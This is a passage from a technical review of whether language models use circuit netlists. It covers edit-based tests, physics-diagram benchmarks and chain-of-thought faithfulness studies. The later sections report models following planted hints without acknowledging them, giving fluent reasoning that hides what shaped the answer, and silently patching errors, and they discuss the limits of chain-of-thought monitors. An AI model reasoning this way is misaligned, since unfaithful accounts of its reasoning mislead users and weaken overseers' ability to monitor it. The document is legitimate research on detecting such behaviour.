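
The resistors are in series, so the total resistance is 9 ohms and the current is 2 amperes. The experimenter then changes two node names, so that both resistors connect N1 to ground:

```
V1 N1 0
R1 N1 0
R2 N1 0
```

The 3-ohm and 6-ohm resistors are now in parallel, so their combined resistance is (3 × 6)/(3 + 6) = 2 ohms and the current is 9 amperes. A solver that ignored the netlist and assumed a series circuit would answer 2 amperes for both circuits.

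Moving only one terminal would not work here. If R1 moved to ground and R2 stayed where it was, N2 would have only one connection, and ngspice would normally report a problem. In larger circuits, moving one terminal is often enough. In problem 46, changing R1's line from `R1 N1 N2` to `R1 N1 N4` gives a valid circuit in which the power in R3 is 729 watts instead of 3,249. When GPT-4o had no netlist, its loop equations described this same circuit.

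The experimenter also needs edits that should not change the answer. *On Memorization* makes this distinction for logic puzzles. Some of its variations rename the roles or reorder the statements, which leaves the solution alone, while others change the puzzle itself. A harmless edit of the series circuit could look like this:

```
R2 K 0
V1 N1 0
R1 K N1
```

The lines are in a different order, N2 has become K, and R1's nodes have swapped places. The current is still 2 amperes.

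The basic measure is the rate at which answers change after an edit, minus the rate at which they change when the same prompt is run again. Suppose a model answers 2 amperes in 90% of runs with the original netlist and 9 amperes in the rest. Two runs of that prompt will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If the model answers 9 amperes in 80% of runs with the edited, parallel netlist and 2 amperes in the other 20%, a run with the original netlist and a run with the edited one will disagree 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. The measure is 74 − 18 = 56 percentage points. If the model ignored the netlist, both rates would be 18% and the measure would be zero.

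The measure can miss an effect when a model's answers to the original prompt are very inconsistent. If a model split its answers evenly between 2 and 9 amperes with the original netlist and always answered 9 with the edited one, both rates would be 50%, and the measure would be zero even though the edit clearly changed the answers. Subtracting the average of the two prompts' rerun rates instead fixes this. The edited prompt has a rerun rate of zero, so the average is 25%, and the measure becomes 50 − 25 = 25 points. The corrected measure is zero only if the two prompts produce the same mix of answers.

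A baseline is still needed when the randomness is turned off. Herbst and colleagues set their models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that identical prompts would give identical outputs. The rerun rate is then zero, but a trivial change in the text can still change a model's answer, and the harmless edits show how often this happens. If 30% of answers changed after a harmless edit and 35% after a change of connections, the model would mostly be reacting to the wording. If the figures were 5% and 75%, it would clearly be using the connections.

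A changed answer shows that the model used the netlist, but the new answer also has to be checked. A model whose answer went from 2 to 9 amperes used the new connections correctly. One whose answer went from 2 to 6 amperes may have noticed that R1 now connects N1 to ground but overlooked R2. Comparing the equations as well would catch edits that affect the model's working but not its final answer.

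If a question includes a diagram, the experimenter can edit only the netlist so that it contradicts the diagram, as in the five-prompt design described earlier. This measures only which source the model uses when the two disagree. The model might follow the diagram in that case and still rely on the netlist when there is no diagram, so the test should include prompts with and without one.

Testing 100 circuits would take only 400 responses per model, because each circuit needs two runs of the original prompt, one run after a harmless edit and one after a change of connections. Rates of 18% and 74% would each have a standard error of about four points, so an effect as large as the one in the example would be easy to detect. An effect of five points would be hard to distinguish from chance without many more circuits.

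## Physics problems stated in words, drawn in diagrams, or with the diagram hidden

Physics benchmarks offer another kind of perturbation test, in which researchers keep a problem the same but move its information from words into a drawing, or remove the drawing. These studies don't give models netlists, but they show how well models work from a structure described in words and how well they score without the drawing a question was meant to require.

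### One problem in four forms

For *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 physics problems, 389 of them on electromagnetism, and prepared four versions of each with the same correct answer. The first is all text. In the second, a drawing shows the structure of the system, such as the wiring of a circuit, while the text gives the variables and their values. The third moves the variables and values onto the drawing. The fourth is a single image with the drawing and the question in handwriting.

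The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the 15 models, the average of all 15, and 100 Chinese high-school students. The last column is the share of problems solved in all four versions.

| Solver | All text | Structure drawn | Variables drawn too | One image | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4 | 64.1 | 55.8 | 53.0 | 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 56.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 |
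| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0 | 72.0 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 47.0 |
| Average of 15 models | 49.2 | 46.1 | 38.7 | 35.8 | 21.4 |
| Students | 54.0 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 56.0 | 49.0 |

Moving the structure into a drawing lowered scores by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and moving the variables lowered them by another 7.4. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, skews the first average because its score rose by 17.5 points when the structure was drawn. Without it, the average drop from moving the structure is 4.5 points. Moving the variables still had a larger average effect, and it lowered every model's score.

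A model may read "12 ohms" correctly and then attach it to the wrong resistor. *PhysAlign* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured errors of this kind in ten models. After correctly recognising a detail in a physics diagram, the models still gave it the wrong physical role in 13.8% to 60.3% of cases, depending on the model.

The students did slightly better with drawings than without. They were also more consistent than GPT-5.4. The students solved 49.0% of the problems in all four versions, and their lowest score on any one version was 54.0%. GPT-5.4 solved 32.6% in all four versions, and its lowest score was 53.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within two points of the students, or four problems in the 200-problem subset that both received. If the same students saw all four versions, they may have recognised some problems and repeated their answers, which would make them look more consistent.

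Some of the models' inconsistency is probably ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5.4 solved 539 of 800 problems when they were stated in text and 513 when the structure was drawn, a net loss of 26. But it solved only 79.6% of those 539 again in the drawn version, so about 110 problems went from right to wrong and about 84 went from wrong to right. The paper doesn't report a rerun of the text version, which would show how many answers change between runs of the same problems.

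The size of the loss also depends on the problems. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 100% on mechanics and electromagnetism problems that could be solved only with the diagram. On SeePhys Pro, the same model scored 46.2% when the structure and variables were both in the drawing. In *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026), the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash still scored lower when questions came as images rather than text.

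One of the published failures involves a problem with no figure. Two strings hold an object inside an accelerating cart, and the text puts string 1 on the right and string 2 on the left. The model worked out that one string would go slack, but then cited "the usual labeling in the figure" and took string 1 to be the left one.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues classify this as an oversimplified force model. But their reference answer also requires one string to go slack, so the model got the physics right but swapped the strings. It replaced the arrangement stated in the text with a more usual one, much as a solver might assume that R1 is next to the source without checking R1's line in the netlist.

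### Training with the images blacked out

The same researchers tested whether training would make models better at using diagrams. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and is trained to favor the attempts that earn a reward. The reward was mainly for a correct final answer. The training set contained about 8,000 physics problems that GPT-5-mini had classified as needing their images.

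A control run replaced every training image with a black rectangle but left the images in the test problems intact. Qwen3-VL-4B improved slightly more in this run than it did when trained with the real images. If the model could earn rewards only by reading the images, it should have learned very little without them.

| Test version | Before training | Trained with images | Trained with black images |
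|---|---|---|---|
| All text | 9.9% | 18.3% | 20.9% |
| One image | 6.4% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| Gap, in points | 3.5 | 7.5 | 7.9 |

The gap between text and image scores widened after both kinds of training, partly because all the scores rose. The image score was 65% of the text score before training, 59% after normal training and 62% after blind training. Neither kind of training made the model much better or worse at using images relative to text. The model mostly seems to have become better at physics problems in general.

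A model can learn from problems it cannot properly solve because thousands of them share patterns. Even without its image, a question may contain answer options, numbers that suggest a formula, or wording typical of a certain kind of problem. A model that fills in the missing arrangement with the most common one will sometimes be right and earn the reward.

To test this explanation, the researchers deleted text from the training problems. Blind training still raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score on MathVerse, a mathematics benchmark with diagrams, by up to 26.6 points when a quarter of the text was deleted, but the gain was close to zero when all of it was. On MMK12, a second mathematics benchmark, the gain fell from 19.0 points to less than one. The physics results were noisier, but deleting all the text still removed almost all of the gain.

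They then deleted one kind of text at a time, such as numbers, formulas or answer options. In mathematics, the answer options were clearly one source of the gains. In physics, blind training usually still helped whichever kind of text was deleted, which suggests that the model relied on many weak cues.

The gains probably did not come from some peculiar effect of the black images themselves, because they stayed positive when the researchers blacked out between 10% and 90% of the training images, and did not rise or fall steadily with the percentage. The gains also did not come only from learning the required answer format. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B had largely mastered the format, its score on MMK12 rose by another 21.2 points with real images and 19.1 with black ones.

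Real images did help on some tests. In the same comparison on MathVerse, the gains were 9.6 points with real images and 3.9 with black ones. Many of these figures come from the best of repeated checks during training, so they probably overstate the lasting improvement.

Blind training shows what a model can learn without images, but it doesn't show that the trained model ignores them. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang et al., 2026) tested both questions on geometry problems. Training a small model with real images raised its accuracy by 23.8 points, and training it with grey rectangles instead raised it by 12.5. But when the test images were replaced with grey rectangles, neither trained model scored more than two points above the untrained model, also tested on grey images. The blind-trained model therefore needed real images at test time, although it was trained without them.

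The researchers then wrote questions whose wording gave no clue to the answer, such as asking for the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot. They paired each plot with a copy that differed in one detail, which often changed the answer to the same question. Training with real images raised a larger model's accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5%. Blind training had produced essentially no gain when the researchers compared the two methods partway through.

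### Taking the diagram away at test time

A simpler control is to remove the diagram from the test question. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *SeePhys*, an earlier benchmark of 2,000 physics questions. Physics experts judged that about three quarters of the questions need their diagrams. The table shows accuracy on those questions with the diagram, with a written description of it, and with neither.

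| Model | Diagram | Description | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% | 40.3% | 32.0% |
| o4-mini | 46.5% | 40.5% | 29.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.9% | 22.8% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17.1% | 15.9% | 10.1% |

Without the diagram, o4-mini still got 64% as many answers right as it did when the diagram was shown. The questions are open-ended, so lucky guesses probably explain little of this. The models may have recognised standard problems or assumed a typical arrangement, and the experts may have misjudged some questions.

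Ten of the 12 models still did better with the description than with the question alone, and o4-mini gained more than ten points. This is good evidence that models can use structure given only in words. The benefit may be larger than the scores show, because o4-mini wrote the descriptions and may have misread some of the diagrams.

Circuit diagrams, wave motion and coordinate systems were among the diagram types whose removal lowered o4-mini's scores most. The paper shows this in a chart but doesn't state the scores. It also gives several examples of models misreading circuits. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed that two light bulbs were still in series after a switch closed. In another, o4-mini wrongly concluded that closing a switch would short-circuit a bulb.

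Xiang, Li and colleagues classify the first of these as a modelling flaw and the second as a visual misinterpretation, although both are false claims about connections. Of 100 errors by o4-mini, they classified 61 as modelling flaws and 15 as visual misinterpretations. The 15 visual misinterpretations could therefore be an undercount of misread connections.

Models can also do well without images in other fields. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six general and medical benchmarks without telling the models. Four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy. In a separate test, models often confidently described images they had never received.

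Figures like these can overstate what a model can do without the image, because they include lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 50% with images and 40% without them on four-option questions. It has kept 80% of its accuracy, but guessing alone would produce 25%. Subtracting 25 points from each score leaves 25 with images and 15 without, so the model has kept only 60%. When Ye and colleagues made this correction for a small model, the share it kept fell from 83% to 27% on one benchmark and from 85% to 66% on another.

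Some models appear to do better without the diagram. *OmniPhys* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on difficult Chinese physics questions. The table shows results for questions with a definite answer, such as multiple-choice questions. A model received credit only if both its answer and its reasoning were fully correct.

| Model | Diagram | Description | Question only | Used to select the questions |
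|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.78% | 4.95% | 5.82% | Yes |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 3.03% | 5.58% | 7.03% | Yes |
| GLM-4.6v | 4.00% | 6.42% | 8.12% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.82% | 16.12% | 15.88% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.03% | 2.18% | 3.88% | No |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.55% | 4.00% | 2.55% | No |
| o4-mini | 7.23% | 6.55% | 6.79% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.88% | 8.12% | 5.70% | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.45% | 2.55% | 1.33% | No |

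The researchers suggest that images or descriptions may act as noise for some models. The way they chose the questions is another possible explanation. They selected the hardest tenth of the benchmark, mostly by how badly five models had done on each question. Those five included GPT-5.2, Qwen3-VL-Plus and GLM-4.6v, the three models that improved most without the diagram.

The selection therefore favoured questions on which these models had misread the diagram or answered wrongly by chance. Of the five models in the table that were not used to select questions, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better without the diagram, and by less than one point. Gemini 3 Pro was used to select questions but still lost almost ten points without the diagram, so it clearly used the diagrams. GPT-5.2's score on open-ended questions also fell without the diagram, from 3.02% to 0.86%. A fair test would use randomly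 chosen questions and several runs of each version.

### From diagrams to netlists

These results only partly apply to netlists. When SeePhys Pro moves information from the text to the drawing, a model that can't read the drawing can't get that information elsewhere. A model might use the text in SeePhys Pro because the information appears only there, yet ignore a netlist that only repeats a diagram.

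Much of the loss in SeePhys Pro also comes from reading images, which a netlist doesn't require. Its all-text version is closer to a question with a netlist and no diagram, but prose can state that two resistors are in series. With a netlist, the model has to work this out from the node names, which was difficult for many models in NetlistBench.

Netlists might help with the step that gave models the most trouble in SeePhys Pro, which was attaching values to the right parts of a system. A netlist gives each value next to its component's name, whereas in a drawing the model has to use a label's position to tell which component it belongs to. A model reading a netlist should therefore be less likely to assign R2's resistance to R3, though it could still get the connections wrong.

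In another experiment, Ye and colleagues added captions that answered the training questions and kept the images and rewards the same. With the captions, the model's improvement at finding the right point in an image was nearly two thirds smaller, because it could earn the reward by reading the caption without learning to read the image. This setup is closer to circuit problems that include both a diagram and a netlist, where training might similarly teach the model to rely on whichever is easier and neglect the other.

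Researchers could adapt blind training to test this by training a model on circuit problems with scrambled netlist connections, then testing it on problems with correct netlists and no diagrams. If it improved as much as a model trained on correct netlists, the gains would not be evidence that either model had learned to read connections.

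## Experiments on whether a chain of thought reports what shaped the answer

Most people who read a model's circuit solution can't rerun the prompt with an altered netlist. They have one solution and can see whether it mentions the netlist. How much they can infer from this about whether the model used the netlist depends on how often the model mentions a netlist it has used and how often it mentions one it hasn't.

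Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that the model used the netlist. If the model mentions the netlist in 90% of the solutions that use it and 10% of those that don't, a mention raises that probability to 90%, and the absence of one lowers it to 10%. If both rates are 60%, the probability stays at 50% whether or not the model mentions the netlist. No published study appears to have measured these rates for netlists, but researchers have measured how often models acknowledge other parts of a prompt that changed their answers.

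### Planting a hint

In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, because the hint very probably caused the switch. They then count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

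Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the best-known results in 2025. When the models followed a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 exam questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint. In 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint, the model switched to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those runs' chains of thought. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

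Young also scored the chains a second way, using a program to search for telltale phrases and three other models to judge the chains in which the program found none. The table compares the two methods for the five hints that consist of added text.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
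| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap in the professor row probably exists because the methods measure different things. The phrase search counted any chain with words like "the professor believes", while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. So most chains mentioned the professor, but many then gave other reasons for the answer, even though the model had switched to the professor's option. A chain of thought can therefore mention a source that the model followed and still present the answer as independently reasoned.

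Rates also vary between studies of the same model. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model. With this much variation, a reader can't apply any one of these rates to netlists.

### Reasons a model might not mention a netlist

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought and then a shorter answer for the user. Young searched each part separately for hint-related words and found them in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case, with such words in 93.0% of its chains and 0.0% of its answers. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgment of the hint. A simpler explanation is that a short answer usually justifies the chosen option and leaves out how the model arrived at it.

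Users often see only the answer, not the reasoning that came before it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold their models' raw reasoning. A summary may be available, but it can omit something the original mentioned.

Given the 28.6% figure, a visible answer that doesn't mention the netlist might be only weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Suppose a model mentions the netlist in 28.6% of the answers that use it and 10% of those that don't. Starting from even odds, the probability that the model used the netlist falls only to 44% if the answer doesn't mention it, and rises to 74% if it does. The 10% is an assumption, and the strength of a mention as evidence depends heavily on it. If the model mentioned the netlist equally often whether or not it used it, a mention would provide no evidence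 of use.

A netlist is also a helpful hint, and models may have less reason to mention helpful hints than harmful ones. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The test covered only one model and one kind of puzzle, but the pattern is plausible, because a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working and so gives it something to discuss.

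*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) placed identical text either in the user's message or in the output of a tool. All 15 models acknowledged the text more often when it came from the user. An engineering assistant that opens a netlist file with a tool might therefore mention the netlist less often than a model that gets the same netlist in the question.

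A model's rate of acknowledging a cue can change while its use of the cue stays almost the same. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), adjusting the internal activity of Google's Gemma-3 12B raised its rate of acknowledgment from 47% to 54%, but the share of cases in which it used the cue barely changed, from 71% to 70%.

Similar problems occur without planted hints, which are artificial. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one film came out before another and then the opposite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes to one such question in all 25 runs and yes to its reverse in 23 of 25, changing the release date it gave for a film to fit its answer. Depending on the model, between 3.2% and 19.6% of pairs met the researchers'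 criteria for unfaithful reasoning. They acknowledge that the inconsistency might instead arise because a question's wording affects which facts a model recalls.

The same study describes models that make an error and silently correct it. In a problem about bananas, GPT-4o wrote the impossible equation y = 2 × y, then used y = 2 × 70 = 140 without mentioning the change. GPT-4o's false statement about virtual ground in problem 199 of CIRCUIT follows the same pattern.

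### Clues that take work

A model can follow a suggested answer by copying one letter, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines clues that take more work to use. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, used hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept those that the model got wrong in all ten attempts. If the model solved one of these with a clue in the prompt, the answer had almost certainly come from the clue.

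METR wrote 131 clues. Some contained the answer itself, while others required a calculation. In one, a record of a software change, the answer was the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer was 4,056.

METR also measured how well each model could work out a clue without writing any reasoning. When a model couldn't do this, its chain of thought nearly always showed the steps. Among 21,272 such solutions, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor said that it was using a clue.

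That result depends on a generous definition of faithfulness. METR counts a chain as faithful in a "relaxed" sense if it contains every major step, even if it gives a false account of where the steps came from. For the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a chain passes if it claims that a dream suggested multiplying 8 by 2, and then adds 7. When METR checked only whether the chains acknowledged the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues, and the chains showed the calculation much more reliably than its source.

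The written calculation is often enough to tell whether a model solved a problem or used a clue. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had solved the problem. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the solutions that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Even for clues that required no written reasoning, it identified 99% of the solutions that used them. A model that gives the correct answer to a problem it can't solve probably leaves an obvious gap in its derivation.

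Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote a prompt that pushed models to use them. It then kept only the clues that the Claude models used at least 95% of the time, with a lower threshold for Qwen models. This is an important limitation, because a model that uses a source only occasionally, and without encouragement, might show fewer signs of it in its chain of thought.

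A netlist is more like one of METR's complex clues than like a suggested answer. The only voltages a solver could copy from it are any source values it states. To get from the six lines of problem 46 to 3,249 watts, a solver has to match node names, set up an equation and solve it. The NetlistBench results with and without reasoning suggest that many models need to write down at least part of this work. So if a netlist determined which circuit a model analysed, the netlist's connections should appear in the model's working, even if the word "netlist" does not.

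The comparison fails in two ways. Some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, can read connections without writing anything, so they could begin a solution with a finished equation. Also, METR's clue was the only practical way to get the right answer, whereas a circuit diagram usually shows the same connections as the netlist. Correct equations look the same whether the model read the diagram or the netlist, so a detector like METR's would find no difference.

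### Text against a sufficient image

In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to tell from a chain of thought whether a model had followed an image or a piece of text. They studied 18 models that accept both images and text, including six reasoning models.

The first experiment tracked when a model settles on its answer by measuring the probability it gave each option after each step of the chain. Many models had settled before they wrote anything or within a few steps, and the later steps mostly reinforced the choice. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B settled after a median of six steps when its answer was right and one step when it was wrong.

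Reasoning can still overturn an early commitment, though. On 436 mathematics problems with diagrams and full text, the same model initially favoured a wrong answer in 309 cases. Reasoning corrected 185 of those and changed only 5 of the 127 initially correct answers to wrong ones.

One of the failures closely resembles a misread circuit. Two straight lines cross, one angle measures 50 degrees, and the question asks for another. The diagram shows that the two angles are opposite each other, so both are 50 degrees. Two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models assumed the angles were adjacent, used the rule for adjacent angles to get 180 − 50 = 130, and didn't go back to check. A solver that starts by wrongly assuming that R1 and R2 are in series can make the same kind of mistake, even if the rest of its work is competent.

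The researchers then tested models with text that conflicted with an image. Each problem's image contained the whole question, so a model could solve it without any other text. They kept the problems a model usually got right and added a written hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They compared ten runs with the hint to ten without it and confirmed that nearly every type of hint shifted answers.

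Another model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, read the chains of thought as a monitor. In one test, the researchers told it what the hint was and asked whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the other, they didn't mention a hint and asked only whether the reasoning relied on the image. The score combines the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags with the share of uninfluenced answers that it doesn't flag. Perfect monitoring scores 1.0, and random guessing scores 0.25.

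The paper charts the scores without listing them, but it reports a clear reversal. For models without reasoning training, the monitor did better when asked about the image. These models rarely mentioned the hint, but their short chains of thought showed that the reasoning and the answer were inconsistent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, calculated an angle of 55 degrees, noted that this wasn't among the options, and chose the hinted 90 degrees without explanation. The monitor told about the hint reported that the model had ignored it, while the monitor that checked the image flagged that the answer didn't follow from the reasoning.

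For reasoning models, the monitor did better when it was told about the hint. Their chains of thought were more likely to mention the hint, but they also contained long passages about the image, which could make the answer seem to come from the image. The researchers conclude that fluent reasoning can hide a reliance on text. A second monitor, InternVL3-38B, scored lower on the image question for every model, and a limited check with GPT-5.4-mini gave results similar to the original monitor's.

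Their published example only partly supports this conclusion. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly derived a length of 2√3 from the diagram, then wrote that the professor had chosen a different option and gave the professor's answer, so the professor's influence is visible in the chain of thought. The monitor was also instructed to count an answer as not based on the image if it contradicted what the model had observed there, but it still classified this answer as based on the image. At least some of the difficulty therefore lies in the monitoring.

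This is the closest parallel to a solution that cites a netlist without using it. Such a solution might name N1 to N4 and refer to the netlist repeatedly, but take the circuit from somewhere else. A monitor that looks for references to the netlist would accept it. Circuit solutions are easier to check because a program can compare each claimed connection with the netlist, however fluent the prose is. But if the diagram and the netlist agree, you can't tell from true claims which of them the model followed.

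Asking the model directly may not show whether it used the netlist either. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, whatever document it is given. The model says the answer came from the document if the document supports it, and from its own knowledge if the document is irrelevant. It could have answered from memory both times. Similarly, a model that solved a circuit from the diagram might attribute its solution to the netlist because the two agree.

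### Changing the written steps

Even when a chain of thought describes a connection correctly, the answer may not depend on that description. Several studies have tested for this by resampling or altering the reasoning steps.

Du and colleagues had models finish solutions from many different points. They call a step consequential if it changes the chance of reaching the original answer by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps in one small model's mathematics solutions met that threshold.

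The same method was also used to test the effect of a hint. A small reasoning model read 100 personal anecdotes whose authors most people thought were in the wrong, and gave its own verdict on each. Without a hint, it sided with the author 37% of the time, and 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that the author was not in the wrong, it sided with the author 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained a consequential step. In most responses the hint had settled the answer before the reasoning began, so even the sentences that mentioned the hint made no difference.

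A step can be inconsequential in this sense and still be necessary. If a model always works out correctly which components meet at N2, resampling that line will never change the outcome, even though every later equation depends on it. The method finds the steps where a solution could have gone differently, so it can miss steps that the answer depends on.

Corrupting a step tests dependence more directly. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed a line such as "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", deleted everything after it and measured the model's lead. The lead is the gap between the score the model gives the correct answer and the score of the strongest alternative. The loss is

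(lead with the correct step − lead with the corrupted step) / |lead with the correct step| × 100

A loss of 100 means that the lead has disappeared, and a negative value means that it has grown. On arithmetic word problems, two small models lost about 96% of their lead, so their answers depended on the written steps. On a logic task, Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of the questions correctly, but corrupting a step increased its lead by about half. The written steps seem to have been unnecessary for that task, and even a slight hindrance.

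The researchers also report that steps stop mattering after 70% to 85% of the chain, but their table shows a less consistent pattern. The most influential step is step 5 or 6 of 8 in arithmetic, but it is the last of 16 steps for two of the three models on the logic task. Because the method deletes the rest of the chain, a small loss may also mean only that the earlier steps already contained enough to answer.

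In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested larger models by inserting a flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning. A model passed if its reasoning and answer were consistent with and without the insertion, and if the insertion changed its conclusion somewhere. A model that openly rejects the flawed argument and returns to its original answer therefore fails, although a reader would probably trust it more. Twelve open models failed in 49.7% of cases, most often in mathematics and code, and mostly because the reasoning and the answer didn't match. The study also found that accuracy did not predict faithfulness well.

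The same intervention would work with circuits. An experimenter could begin the solution to problem 46 with "N1 is at +80 V" and see whether the model uses that value in its equations. If the model corrected the sign by citing the order of the nodes on V1's line, that would be much stronger evidence that it used the netlist than writing "From the netlist" at the top of its solution would be.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, judge a chain of thought by whether a reader can use it to predict the model's answer to a changed question. By that standard, "N1 is at −80 V because V1's positive terminal is at ground" is a better explanation than "N1 is at −80 V" alone, because it implies that reversing V1 would give +80 V. When Hase and Potts trained models to write chains that made such predictions easier, a monitor's accuracy at detecting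 the influence of hints rose by 35 points, but the gain was only 2 points for more general changes to a question.

### Following one connection through the model

Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal activity. In activation patching, as *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) explains, they replace part of the activity in one run with activity saved from a run on a different input, then observe the effect on the output. (The "circuits" in such titles are parts of the neural network and have nothing to do with electronics.)

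An experimenter could trace a single detail of problem 46 using two prompts that omit the diagram and differ only in the order of the nodes on V1's line. Both prompts would end with "The voltage at N1 is". Suppose the model gives a minus sign a 95% probability after the original netlist and 5% after the reversed one. The experimenter then runs the reversed prompt again, but copies in the activity from the original run at one layer and one word. If the probability of a minus sign rises to 77%, the patch has restored (77 − 5)/(95 − 5) = 80% of the difference.

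Copying the activity at V1's line in an early layer would restore nearly everything, since that is where the prompts differ. Patches at later words and layers are more informative because they show how information about the order of the nodes reaches the voltage. A similar pair of prompts could differ in whether one of R1's terminals connects to N2 or N4. The experimenter would have to patch before the model writes the relevant equation, because afterwards the model can read the connection from its own text.

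Patching requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers could do it only with open models. It would help explain how the model uses the netlist, but it isn't needed to establish that the model uses it. If swapping the nodes changes the output, the netlist-editing test has already shown this, and if the output stays the same, there is no difference for patching to restore.

No published study appears to have used activation patching on netlists. The closest work examines other conflicts between sources of information. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) applies activation patching to models reading code in which different features suggest different meanings, much as component numbering and node names can suggest different circuits. It warns that results depend on the choice of prompts, the size of the patch and the measure of success. *What Can Activation Patching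 Actually Establish?* (2026) also cautions against using a measurement from one site to describe the rest of a mechanism.

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, studied how models respond when a prompt contradicts something they have learned. They varied how authoritative the prompt's claim sounded and swapped a narrow component of the model's activity between matching runs. The swaps reproduced 30% to 68% of the change in which source the model followed, while control swaps reproduced almost none. The same approach might show how a model chooses between a netlist and a familiar textbook circuit. However, a component identified on one task worked poorly on another, so researchers would probably need to identify a new one for circuit problems.

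*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) used patching to measure the internal effect of an appeal to authority, and compared it with whether the chain acknowledged the appeal. The correlation was 0.006 across 30 chains, too few to show that the two are unrelated. In the nine cases where the answer had changed, the correlation was 0.577, which could also be due to chance.

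Measuring attention would be easier than patching, but it wouldn't prove that the model uses the netlist. Attention determines how much each earlier word contributes to what the model computes at a given point. A model could attend strongly to V1's line in order to copy the name V1, but take the polarity from patterns learned in training. It could also attend to the line and represent the polarity correctly, but not use it in the answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues found an apparent case of this in a task about nested brackets. A simple classifier could predict the nesting depth from Gemma's internal activity with 82% accuracy, yet the model answered none of the questions correctly. A score of exactly zero may partly reflect a formatting problem, but information can still be present in a model without affecting its answer.

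Low attention to V1's line is no better as evidence that the model didn't use it. By the time the model writes its equations, it may have moved the relevant information from that line to a later part of the text.

### What silence, citations and wrong equations show

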